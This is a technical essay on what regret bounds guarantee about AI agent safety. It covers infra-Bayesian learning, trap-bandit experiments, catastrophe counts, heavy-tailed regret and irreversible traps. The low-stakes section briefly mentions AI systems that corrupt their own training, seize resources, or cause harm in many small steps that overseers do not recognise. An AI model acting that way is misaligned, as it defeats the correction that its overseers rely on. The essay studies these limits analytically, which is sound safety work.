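The drawback, shown in the last two rows, is that an infra-Bayesian agent may take the safe arm forever and still satisfy its guarantee when the true probability is 0.75. The agent may do better, since the right-hand column is only a lower limit.

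### What Appel and Kosoy proved

A sublinear regret bound for such hypotheses isn't obvious, because the environment can behave well for a while to mislead the agent. Appel and Kosoy's general theorem bounds the regret of a particular algorithm, for every hypothesis $M$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$, by

$$\text{Reg}_T\;\le\;2T\,\text{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$$

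Here $\text{dec}_\varepsilon$, the *decision-estimation coefficient*, is roughly the reward per step that the agent may have to give up while it can't tell the remaining hypotheses apart to within $\varepsilon$. The algorithm also needs a forecaster whose total inaccuracy is at most $\beta$ and whose total overestimation of rewards is at most $\alpha$. Each bound fails with probability at most $\delta$.

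For a finite class, one can construct a forecaster that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that gains wealth if the market's forecasts keep contradicting it and it turns out to be right. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the forecasts overstate the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays constant under every outcome. No bettor can therefore keep profiting, which limits both kinds of error. The resulting $\beta$ is $\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$, or about 14.5 for 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta=0.001$, which is close to the figure for ordinary Bayesian updating. The overestimate $\alpha$ grows like $\sqrt T$.

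If $\text{dec}_\varepsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and the forecaster's errors grow slowly enough, regret grows no faster than $T^{1-\delta}$ for some $\delta > 0$. If $\text{dec}_\varepsilon$ shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm achieves such a rate. The table gives the rates for specific problems, omitting logarithmic factors except in the third row.

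| Problem | Source | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Linear hypotheses, finitely many outcomes | Kosoy | $Z^2\,(R/s)\sqrt{WT}$ |
| Linear hypotheses, finitely many outcomes | Appel and Kosoy | $Z\,(R/s)\sqrt{WT}$ |
| Linear hypotheses with a gap $g$ | Kosoy | $Z^4W^{5/3}R^2/(s^2g)\cdot\ln T$ |
| Episodes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps | Appel and Kosoy | $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, over $T$ episodes |

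In the first three rows, $Z$ is the dimension of the hypothesis space and $W$ is the number of equations a hypothesis imposes on the outcomes. $R$ describes the scale of the hypotheses, and $s$ describes the angle at which the allowed set meets the boundary of what is possible. Learning is slow when this angle is small. The gap $g$ means, roughly, that whenever a more optimistic hypothesis would lead the agent to a worse arm, the two hypotheses predict clearly different outcomes for that arm.

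Kosoy's algorithm considers every hypothesis that still fits the data, picks the one with the highest guaranteed value, and plays its best arm until the results narrow the field. It is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about everything that the hypothesis leaves open. The analysis assumes that:

- each hypothesis constrains only the average outcome;
- the constraints are linear equations, not inequalities;
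- the reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too abruptly;
- the unknown parameters enter the equations linearly.

The restriction to equations is serious, since "at least 0.3" is an inequality and so are most statements one would want to make about safety. With only two arms, this does no harm. But Kosoy also analyses a family of problems with infinitely many arms in $D$ dimensions, whose constraints approach inequalities, and shows that regret there must grow at least as fast as $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. In 41 dimensions the exponent is 0.95, so, ignoring constants, running for a million steps may do no more than halve the average loss per step.

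Problems with episodes must meet three assumptions: the environment resets, the agent can calculate its reward from what it observes, and the rewards in an episode add up to at most about 1 on average. The $\sqrt T$ rate improves on an earlier bound that grew as $T^{2/3}$, but Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve $\sqrt T$.

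For the warehouse robot, again with constants and logarithms set to one, the bound is $10^7\sqrt T$, so the average loss falls below 1% after $10^{18}$ episodes. The leading term for ordinary hypotheses gave $10^{10}$ episodes, but modelling ten more variables, such as battery charge and wheel wear, raised that to $10^{20}$. An infra-Bayesian robot can leave those variables open. Both $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ are too large to be of practical use, but the comparison suggests that leaving variables open can take fewer episodes than modelling them, in exchange for a weaker guarantee.

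### The trap-bandit experiments

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues reported the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems without states. Their main safety test has two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Some worlds are safe, but in risky ones, pulling the arm with the higher chance of reward also carries a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The reported regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull and runs of 100 steps.

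All the agents start with the same prior over which arm gives more reward. The Bayesian agents also assign a prior probability to the world being risky, and either take the action with the highest expected reward or use posterior sampling. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, and maximises its worst-case expected reward over both possibilities.

| Risky worlds | Prior on risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
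|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | 99% | Bayesian, highest expected reward | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | 99% | Bayesian, posterior sampling | 7.5% | 28.8 | 125 |
| 99% | 1% | Bayesian, highest expected reward | 65.0% | 610 | 960 |
| 99% | 1% | Bayesian, posterior sampling | 64.5% | 595 | 950 |
| 1% | None | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | 1% | Bayesian, highest expected reward | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
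| 1% | 1% | Bayesian, posterior sampling | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds are risky and the Bayesian prior is badly wrong, the infra-Bayesian agent reduces the catastrophe rate from about 65% to 4%. The 65% rate is about what we would expect from an agent that keeps pulling the trapped arm until a catastrophe happens, since 100 pulls with a 1% risk each give a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

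When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6, against 0.4 for the better Bayesian agent. Taking the worse arm at every step would give a regret of 40. The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives more reward, but that arm would contain the trap in a risky world, and the agent avoids it for the rest of the run.

I would not read much into the size of the advantage in risky worlds. Once an agent knows which arm gives more reward, that arm has the lower expected reward whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4%, so a Bayesian agent with a prior of 10% would have avoided it too. The losing agents had a prior of 1% when the correct figure was 99%. The experiment also tests only the effect of wrong prior weights, not of leaving out the true world, because every agent's hypotheses include it.

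Another of their experiments shows more clearly how much an agent can lose by being cautious. The agent knows only that one arm's chance of giving a reward lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8, and that both may change at every step. It always chooses the second arm, whose chance is at least 0.4, even if the first arm keeps giving rewards more often. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice as correct, since an adversary could be using the first arm as bait. If there is no adversary, the agent can lose up to 0.3 per step forever.

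### What is still assumed

Infra-Bayesianism replaces the assumption that the class contains the true environment with a much weaker one, that some hypothesis in the class is a correct, though possibly incomplete, description of the environment. That description must be correct at every step. The hypothesis that anything can happen always meets this requirement, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward, so low regret against it is trivial to achieve. A designer has to find hypotheses that are general enough to be true and specific enough to guarantee a worthwhile reward, and no theorem shows that a class small enough for an agent to use contains them.

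The light that is on at square-free steps illustrates the uses and limits of a partial hypothesis. Suppose an agent loses 1 at each step when the light is on, and another 1 whenever it takes the bad action, whatever the light does. Under a simple hypothesis, the light is off at every step divisible by 4 or 9 and may be on or off at other steps. This hypothesis is true but incomplete. In the worst case it allows, the light is on two thirds of the time, so an agent that always takes the good action loses at most 0.67 per step on average. The square-free light is actually on for 61% of steps, so an agent that always took the bad action would lose an average of 1.61 per step. Low regret for this hypothesis rules out that behaviour, even though no finite-state machine can generate the light's whole pattern.

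But if the bad action caused a loss of only 0.05, the agent would lose 0.66 per step, which is still within the guarantee. The environment would be more favorable than the hypothesis requires, and the guarantee allows the agent to lose the difference. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If enough good things happen that none of its hypotheses explains, its regret bound does not rule out touching the stove again.

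Kosoy replied in the comments that an agent has to explore, and that a natural algorithm wouldn't touch the stove unless some plausible hypothesis implied that doing so might help. That is probably right about natural algorithms, but it is an argument about which algorithm people would use, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. Kosoy also proposed a stronger requirement that would exclude the behaviour: the agent must converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis. Kosoy then withdrew that version because two hypotheses can both be true of the same world without sharing an optimal policy.

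Whether worst-case reasoning is too cautious depends on which possibilities the designer groups into one hypothesis. The agent in the trap-bandit experiments treats "safe" and "risky" as possibilities within a single hypothesis. That hypothesis guarantees only what the agent can earn in a risky world, so the agent gains nothing by finding out which world it is in. If the designer made them separate hypotheses, sublinear regret for both would require the agent to pull the better-paying arm often enough to find out whether the world is safe. If each pull in a risky world has a 1% chance of catastrophe, the agent needs about 300 pulls without a catastrophe to rule out a risky world with 95% confidence. In a risky world, an agent prepared to make that many pulls has a 95% chance of causing the catastrophe.

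## Low average loss and rare catastrophes

Suppose the agent's hypothesis class contains the true environment and the agent has low regret there, so neither a bad prior nor a missing hypothesis is the problem. Low regret can still include a few disasters, because regret adds up losses of every size and averages them over chance. But low regret does limit the number of disasters, and we can calculate that limit exactly.

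### Charging each action for the value it destroys

Let $V_h^{\max}(s)$ be the highest expected total reward any policy can achieve from state $s$ at step $h$ until the end of the episode. Let $Q_h^{\max}(s,a)$ be the same quantity if the agent takes action $a$ first. The difference $V_h^{\max}(s) - Q_h^{\max}(s,a)$ is how much expected reward the agent loses by taking $a$, which is zero for the best action.

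Suppose the warehouse robot can still expect 15 units of reward in this episode. It cuts a corner and knocks over a shelf, which blocks its route, and now no policy could earn more than 3. Cutting the corner lost the robot 12 units, even if its reward at that step was normal. If cutting the corner knocks over the shelf only one time in four, the average loss is 3 units.

The *performance-difference identity* turns regret into a sum of these losses. For one episode in the true environment,

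$$V_{\mu^*}^{\max}-V_{\mu^*}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\mu^*}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(V_h^{\max}(s_h)-Q_h^{\max}(s_h,a_h)\big)\Big]$$

This is because $Q_h^{\max}(s_h,a_h)$ is the expected reward at step $h$ plus the expected value of $V_{h+1}^{\max}(s_{h+1})$. Each later $V^{\max}$ therefore appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. This leaves the best possible expected reward minus the agent's expected reward.

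No action can destroy a negative amount of value, so no term can offset another. If $N_c$ is the number of actions in the whole run that each destroy at least $c$, and the regret of the run is at most $R$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[N_c]\le \frac{R}{c}$$

If the regret is 5 and each catastrophic action destroys 100 units, the expected number of catastrophic actions is at most 0.05, so the probability of any occurring is at most 5%.

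The bound only covers harm that the best policy would avoid. Suppose a shortcut earns the robot an extra 0.2 units per episode but has a 1% chance of causing a collision, which subtracts 10 units. The shortcut adds 0.1 units on average, so the best policy always takes it. Over a million episodes, this causes about 10,000 collisions and no regret.

### What the best possible rate allows

The usefulness of $R/c$ depends on how small $R$ can be. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that one algorithm has a regret of at most

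$$\min\big\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\;HK\big\}$$

up to logarithmic factors, with high probability, for every number of episodes $K$. This is the minimax rate, so no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case.

In a small problem with 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode, we set the constants and logarithms to one. An episode is worth at most 20 units, and we call it catastrophic if one action loses all 20.

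| Episodes | Bound on regret | Catastrophic episodes the bound allows | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 (vacuous) | 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 (vacuous) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 63,000 | 3,160 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 632,000 | 31,600 | 3.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 6,320,000 | 316,000 | 0.32% |

As the run gets longer, the bound allows a smaller share of catastrophic episodes but a larger number of them. Once the number of episodes $K$ exceeds $SAH$, which is 1,000 here, the bound allows up to $\sqrt{SAHK}$ catastrophes. It therefore cannot rule out 1,000 catastrophes in any run of 1,000 episodes or more.

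These figures understate the bound in Zhang and colleagues' theorem because they leave out the factor $\sqrt{\log^5(SAHK/\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. For a million episodes and a $\delta$ of 1%, this factor is more than 3,000, which makes the bound vacuous. With the factor included, the bound becomes smaller than the trivial one only after about 60 billion episodes. For posterior sampling, the extra term in Goo and Hong's theorem would allow another 10,000 catastrophic episodes, and their result is also an average over the prior.

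An agent with a regret of 632,000 may have caused no catastrophes and instead lost 0.63 units in each of the million episodes by being a little slow. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) objects to regret because it does not distinguish a few large losses from many small ones. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether a treatment policy causes a few severe complications or many minor side effects.

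They also proved that an algorithm with sublinear expected regret in every two-armed bandit can never stop trying actions that look inferior, though it can try them less and less often. The three-patient trial lost cures indefinitely because it never revised a wrong conclusion. The same can happen to any algorithm that is almost certain to try an inferior-looking action only a fixed number of times, however long it runs.

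If we accept a small probability $\delta$ of failure, we can ask for a stronger guarantee. Dann and colleagues define an algorithm as *Uniform-PAC* if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of episodes that lose more than $\varepsilon$ stays below a fixed polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, for all $\varepsilon$ at once. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Their algorithm UBEV has this property. In the small problem, with constants and logarithms set to one, its guarantee allows at most 800,000 episodes that lose more than half of the available reward, even in an endless run. Dividing the minimax regret bound by 10 gives another limit on the number of these episodes. That limit is lower for any run shorter than about 160 million episodes, but it keeps growing with the length of the run.

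### Why a heavier penalty does not help

Penalizing catastrophes more by scaling up the rewards does not reduce the number that the theorem allows. Suppose the designer multiplies the rewards by 1,000, so that a ruined episode loses 20,000 units of reward instead of 20. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, so to apply it the designer has to divide the rewards by 1,000 and multiply the resulting bound by 1,000. Over a million episodes, the regret bound rises from 632,000 to 632 million. Dividing that by the 20,000 units lost in each ruined episode gives 31,600 catastrophic episodes, the same as before.

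If an episode can lose at most $B$, the regret bound is about $B\sqrt{SAHK}$. A catastrophe loses about $B$, so the bound allows about $\sqrt{SAHK}$ catastrophes regardless of $B$.

Increasing only the penalty for a catastrophe can make the calculation worse. Suppose ordinary rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but a catastrophe at any step gives a reward of −1,000. The range of rewards at each step is now 1,001, so the regret bound is about 633 million. Each catastrophe reduces the total reward by about 1,000, so the bound allows about 633,000 of them. The guarantee about ordinary work is also weaker. If the possible loss per episode is 20,000, it takes a billion episodes for the bound on the average loss to fall below 20, the most that ordinary work can earn in an episode.

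A heavier penalty still makes an agent less willing to take an action it already suspects is dangerous. The worst-case bound doesn't reflect this because it also covers agents that have no idea which actions are dangerous and have to find out.

Zhang and colleagues prove a sharper bound for problems where the best policy does little harm. If the agent minimises costs and the best policy has an expected cost of $c^*$ per episode, regret is at most about

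$$\sqrt{SAH^2K\,c^*}+SAH^2$$

Suppose the costs measure only harm and the best policy causes none. The first term is then zero. In the small problem, the second term is 20,000, equivalent to 1,000 ruined episodes, and it hardly grows with the length of the run. That problem has exactly 1,000 combinations of state, action and step, and roughly speaking, an agent that starts with no information may have to ruin an episode to learn about each one. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the second term in the worst case. If the best policy instead has a cost of 0.01 per episode, the first term allows about 700 more ruined episodes in a million.

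This is much better than 31,600, but the losses leave out useful work. If doing nothing causes no harm, an agent that does nothing has zero regret.

### Low regret with unlimited peaks

In a control problem, we may care about the worst moment of a run more than the average. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, analysed a system whose state is a single number $x_t$, which we can picture as a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane:

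$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad x_0=0$$

The controller chooses the steering $u_t$. An adversary chooses a disturbance $w_t$ between −1 and 1, such as a gust of wind. The constant $a$ determines how strongly a deviation carries over to the next step, and the controller knows only that $a$ lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The *peak* is the largest distance $|x_t|$ that the vehicle reaches.

Ho proved that the smallest peak any controller can guarantee is $1+\Delta$. In the worst case with $\Delta=5$, a gust first moves the vehicle from 0 to 1, which gives no information about $a$ because $a$ was multiplied by zero. The controller has no reason to steer one way rather than the other, so it does nothing. If $a$ is 5 and another gust adds 1, the vehicle reaches 6. The controller can now calculate $a$ exactly and keep the distance at 1 or less from then on.

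The controller that achieves this optimum tracks the interval of values of $a$ that fit the data and steers as if the midpoint were the true value. It never experiments. Posterior sampling would instead steer using a value drawn at random from the interval. If it drew 4 when the true value was −5, the vehicle could reach 10 on the second step.

To show that low regret doesn't limit the peak, Ho adds deliberate pushes of unboundedly growing size to the optimal controller at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each push takes the vehicle far from the centre, but after a deviation of size $|x|$, the next observation narrows $a$ to an interval of width $2/|x|$, whatever the adversary does. The controller therefore recovers within a few steps, however large the push.

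Suppose a step counts as a mistake if the distance exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, for some small $\varepsilon$. A controller that knew $a$ would never make one. Each push causes at most three mistakes. In a million steps there are 19 pushes, so regret is at most 57 plus a constant for the start of the run. Regret grows only logarithmically with time, but the peak has no limit.

Counting mistakes ignores their size, so Ho repeats the comparison with a cost of $|x_t|$ per step. The pushes now grow like $\sqrt t$, and regret like $\sqrt T$. The optimal controller does worse by this measure. Suppose $a=1$ and the only gust of wind moves the vehicle to 1/6. With $\Delta=5$, the controller's observations are too imprecise to exclude any value of $a$ between −5 and 5. The middle of that interval is 0, so the controller doesn't steer, and the vehicle stays at 1/6 forever. A controller that knew $a$ would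 have returned it to the centre at once, so regret is $(T-1)/6$.

For $\Delta=5$ and about 2.1 million steps, the pushing controller's regret is the highest that Ho found against 80 simulated adversaries.

| Controller | Peak | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the peak | At most 6 | 350,000 in the example above |
| Same, with growing pushes | More than 10,000 | About 50,000 |

A designer who compared them by regret would choose the second. Its regret bound holds for every allowed $a$ and every disturbance, so averaging over a prior wouldn't expose the problem.

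Nobody would build the pushing controller on purpose, and the setting is narrow. The state is a single number, the controller can apply any correction without penalty, and an adversary controls the disturbance. The deviations can also grow without limit, whereas most regret theorems assume bounded rewards. Ho notes that experiments can be part of the best policy when squared costs add up over time. The example still shows that a proof of slowly growing regret can't, by itself, rule out an enormous deviation.

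### Bad luck that lasts

An expectation can also hide large differences between runs. To measure the loss in a single run of a bandit algorithm, we multiply the number of times it takes each inferior action by how much worse that action is on average, then add up the results. This total, $R(T)$, varies between runs because the rewards are random, and its average is the regret.

In a fixed bandit, the lowest possible regret grows like $\log T$. Posterior sampling achieves this, and so does KL-UCB, which chooses the action whose average reward could plausibly be highest. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, showed that algorithms tuned to reach the lowest possible regret have a heavy tail. For most continuous reward distributions,

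$$\Pr\big(R(T)>x\big)\approx\frac1x$$

for $x$ between a small power of $T$ and a constant fraction of $T$. The approximation gets the power of $x$ right but ignores constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, the chance of losing reward during most of the run is therefore roughly one in a million.

That chance is about as high as the expected regret allows. By Markov's inequality, which also gives $R/c$, the probability of losing more than $x$ is at most the expected regret divided by $x$. When regret grows like $\log T$, this bound is only slightly larger than $1/x$. A better analysis of these algorithms therefore could not prove a much stronger guarantee about individual runs from their low expected regret.

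Early bad luck with the best action is the likely cause of a very bad run. Once an action looks inferior, the algorithm tries it only about $\log T$ times in $T$ steps, so a short unlucky streak can make it underrate the best action for a long time. It would overrate an inferior action for equally long only with good luck on almost every step, which is far less likely.

We can calculate the odds. Suppose the two actions have average rewards $m_1>m_2$, and the better one happens to produce rewards that look as if its average were $z<m_2$. Let $D(z,m)$ be the relative entropy between reward distributions with averages $z$ and $m$. The algorithm gives up on the action for $T$ steps after about $\log T/D(z,m_2)$ tries. The probability that the better action produces such a streak is about $e^{-nD(z,m_1)}$ for $n$ tries, so the probability of the whole sequence is about

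$$T^{-D(z,m_1)/D(z,m_2)}$$

For normally distributed rewards with equal variance, the exponent is $(m_1-z)^2/(m_2-z)^2$. With averages $m_1=1$ and $m_2=0$, it is 4 if $z=-1$ and 1.2 if $z=-9$, and it approaches 1 as $z$ becomes more negative. A very bad run is therefore most likely to come from a few extremely poor rewards.

If a drug either cures a patient or doesn't, no result can be worse than a failure to cure. With cure rates of 90% and 50%, the exponent for KL-UCB is $\ln 0.1/\ln 0.5$, or 3.3, so very bad runs are much rarer. But with rates of 55% and 50%, the exponent is only 1.15. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends this analysis to algorithms that don't assume a particular family of reward distributions, and gives the exact exponent for rewards with finitely many possible values.

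The heavy tail makes expected regret a poor guide to variation between runs. Fan and Glynn show that where the $1/x$ law holds, the average of $R(T)^2$ grows almost as fast as $T$. Ignoring constants, the expected regret over a million steps is about 14, and the standard deviation is about 1,000.

The tail becomes heavier if the algorithm's assumptions are slightly wrong. Suppose the algorithm is designed for independent rewards, but each reward's deviation from the average is half the previous deviation plus fresh noise. Even if the algorithm uses the right variance, the probability of choosing the worse action on more than half the steps falls only about as fast as $T^{-1/3}$. For a million steps, that is 1% instead of one in a million. Expected regret grows at least about as fast as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\log T$.

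### Paying for a lighter tail

More exploration makes these runs rarer with a modest increase in expected regret. If KL-UCB explores $1+b$ times as much, its expected regret rises by the same factor, and Fan and Glynn show that the tail of the regret distribution falls at least as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$. Doubling exploration therefore doubles the expected regret but reduces a one-in-a-million risk to about one in a trillion. The extra exploration also protects against moderate errors in the assumed variance.

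Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) proved in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* that no algorithm can have both logarithmic regret and a risk that falls exponentially. Their algorithm gives up logarithmic regret, and it explores more at the start and less near the end than standard ones do. Its worst-case regret is still close to $\sqrt T$, and with $n$ actions, the probability of losing more than $x$ is at most about $e^{-x/\sqrt{nT}}$, ignoring constants in the exponent.

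The same researchers later worked out the whole trade-off. In *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023), they showed that if a designer allows the regret in a fixed bandit to grow like $T^\beta$, and the algorithm knows $T$ in advance, the probability of a very large loss can fall like $e^{-T^\beta}$, and no faster. For a million steps, with constants and logarithmic corrections left out, this gives:

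| Design | Expected regret | Probability of losing reward on most steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the lowest expected regret | 14 | $10^{-6}$ |
| Twice the exploration | 28 | $10^{-12}$ |
| Regret allowed to grow like $T^{1/4}$ | 32 | $10^{-14}$ |
| Regret allowed to grow like $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | $10^{-434}$ |

The trade-off in the second row looks favorable, so a designer who cares about single runs has little reason to use an algorithm tuned only for expected regret.

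But a light tail limits the total loss in a run and does not prevent individual disasters. With two actions and a million steps, $\sqrt{nT}$ is about 1,400. The exponential bound barely constrains losses below that, so if one catastrophe adds 100 to the loss, the bound does not make a run with 14 of them unlikely. Extra exploration may even cause some of these catastrophes.

### When the average is what matters

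In many jobs, no action is catastrophic. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much. In such situations we care only about average behaviour over a long period, and a regret bound is close to the guarantee we want.

Christiano's formal version charges each decision separately, as the performance-difference identity does. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the AI system outputs $y$ at time $t$ and makes aligned decisions from then on. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that one output can make to $U_t$, and let $k$ be the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from new data. The goal is to lose at most about

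$$\rho\,k\sqrt T$$

over $T$ decisions, compared with an aligned system. If the situation changes, the system may perform badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much.

Suppose a website recommends a million articles a day and updates its system after every 100 recommendations. A bad recommendation costs it at most 10 cents. After 100 days, the bound on the total loss is $100,000 with constants set to one, compared with $10 million if every recommendation were as bad as possible. The operators don't need to know which recommendations were bad, or to prevent any particular one. The heavy tail also matters less here, because they can notice a long run of poor results and intervene.

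Under the same formula, a system can quickly leave this regime. If a single decision can destroy everything of value, $\rho$ is as large as the total at stake and the bound is useless from the first step. A long delay has a similar effect even when each decision is minor. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a system, each copy makes one decision a minute, and retraining takes a day. Then $k$ is 14.4 million. The bound is better than the trivial $\rho T$ only when $T$ exceeds $k^2$, and at this rate the system would take about 39,000 years to make that many decisions.

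Christiano doesn't expect the low-stakes assumption to hold for powerful AI systems in general. It lets researchers work on finding a good objective without first solving the problem of preventing sudden disasters. It also rules out systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources, since retraining couldn't correct a system that had done either. The usual proof of a regret bound for gradient-based training requires convex losses, which neural networks don't have, though Christiano expects something similar to hold in practice.

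Low stakes don't guarantee a good outcome either. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in thousands of small steps. An AI system could still do great damage there if people didn't understand where the steps were leading. A regret bound would limit this damage only if the reward penalized each step as it happened, and people can't supply that penalty without knowing that the step is harmful.

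## Irreversible mistakes and the limits of learning

Christiano's guarantee for low-stakes decisions relies on someone noticing and correcting mistakes before the losses add up. Correction can't undo a mistake with permanent consequences, and an agent that has to learn which actions are mistakes may have no safe way to find out.

In Kosoy's example, an agent faces a panel with two buttons. One sends it to Heaven, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The other sends it to Hell, where it receives 0. Nothing shows which button is which, and an agent that hasn't pressed either within a minute goes to Hell anyway. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

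The hypothesis class contains two environments. Button A leads to Heaven in environment $X$, and button B does in environment $Y$. If a policy presses A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, its regret over the next $T$ steps is

$$R_T(\pi,X)=(1-q)\,T\qquad\qquad R_T(\pi,Y)=q\,T$$

These add up to $T$ whatever $q$ is, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more. Under a 50:50 prior, the Bayesian regret is

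$$\text{BR}_T(\pi)=\tfrac12(1-q)\,T+\tfrac12\,q\,T=\tfrac{T}{2}$$

which is half of the attainable reward. This holds for every policy that presses a button, including the Bayes-optimal one, so no cleverer algorithm or proof can improve on it. If the prior instead gives $X$ a probability of 0.99, the best policy presses A and has a Bayesian regret of $0.01\,T$. That is much smaller, but it still grows in proportion to $T$.

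The earlier game with two doors looks almost the same, but a wrong choice there lost only one prize. An agent that played it 1,000 times, with the prize always behind the same door, would lose at most one prize in total. Pressing a button is just as informative as opening a door, since one press shows which environment the agent is in, but after a wrong press the agent can no longer use that information.

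A safe way to do nothing doesn't solve the problem either. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a policy whose reward is at most 1 but may be hugely negative. Abstaining teaches it nothing. In one of their impossibility proofs, every situation is so unfamiliar that committing may give a reward of 1 each time or a loss about as large as the number of rounds. With 1,000 rounds, a loss of 999 and equal odds, the regrets are:

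| Policy | Regret if committing is good | Regret if it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Commit once, then do whatever the result favours | 0 | 999 | 499.5 |

The experiment has very slightly lower average regret. But the cautious agent risks only a missed opportunity, while the agent that experiments has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Regret treats a missed benefit and a loss of the same size as equally bad, which a safety guarantee shouldn't do. Liaw and Plaut conclude that in such conditions the agent should always abstain.

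Learning theorists call a class of environments *learnable* if an agent's regret, as a share of the attainable reward, can go to zero in every environment in the class as the horizon grows. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reports a theorem that, for a countable class in which every environment has positive prior weight, Bayesian regret goes to zero exactly when regret does in each environment. Averaging over such a prior therefore doesn't make the class easier to learn. Regret in any one environment is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that environment's prior weight, so it goes to zero if the Bayesian regret does. For the other direction, some finite set of environments holds at least 99% of the prior weight, and once regret is below 1% in all of them, Bayesian regret is below 2%.

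*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* shows that if some policy's average reward approaches the optimum in every environment in a class, the Bayes-optimal policy's average reward does too. No policy can do this with two unlabelled buttons, so Bayes-optimal planning isn't the cause of the failure.

### How standard theory avoids traps

One common solution is to assume that every mistake is recoverable. In a *communicating* environment, for example, the agent can get from any state to any other. Leike and colleagues use a more general condition, which compares an agent that follows the best policy from the start with one that follows the worst policy for a while and then switches to the best. In a recoverable environment, the later the switch, the closer the second agent's value comes to the first's.

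This works because the agent's horizon grows, even though a longer run of bad decisions would seem to do more damage. Under one of the paper's discount functions, $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, an agent at step 100 places 99% of the weight on about the next 110 steps, while an agent at step one million places it on about the next 9,200. A breakdown that lasts 100 steps therefore destroys up to 98% of the value if it starts at step 100, but only up to about 5% if it starts at step one million. The share of value lost to a breakdown of any fixed length becomes negligible as the horizon grows.

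Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same limit to define a trap. Let $V(s,\gamma)$ be the best value available from state $s$ with discount factor $\gamma$, and let $Q(s,a,\gamma)$ be the best value available if the agent takes action $a$ first. Action $a$ leads into a trap if

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}Q(s,a,\gamma)\;<\;\lim_{\gamma\to1}V(s,\gamma)$$

so that some of the loss remains however far ahead the agent looks. A disaster that no policy can avoid doesn't count as a trap, because it lowers both sides equally.

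Sublinear regret is a property in the limit, so it doesn't tell us how long recovery takes. Suppose someone can rescue the agent from Hell after 30 years, and the agent acts once per second. The environment now has no traps in Kosoy's sense, and sublinear regret is possible. But for the first 30 years, or about a billion steps, the problem is identical to the original one, and every policy has regret of at least half the attainable reward in one of the two environments.

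The other solution is *episodic learning*, which comes in two versions. In one, the environment resets after each episode. In the other, it doesn't reset, but each episode's regret compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position, so earlier mistakes don't add to the regret of later episodes. Suppose each episode lasts a day, Heaven is worth 1 per day, and the agent presses the wrong button on the first of 1,000 days.

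| Treatment of the following days | Recorded regret | Reward actually lost |
|---|---|---|
| The environment resets every night | 1 | 1 |
| The agent stays in Hell, and so does the policy it is compared with | 1 | 1,000 |
| The agent stays in Hell, and the comparison policy went to Heaven on the first day | 1,000 | 1,000 |

By the measure in the second row, the agent counts as a success from the second day onwards. Every action in Hell is equally bad, so none of its choices is worse than the best one available.

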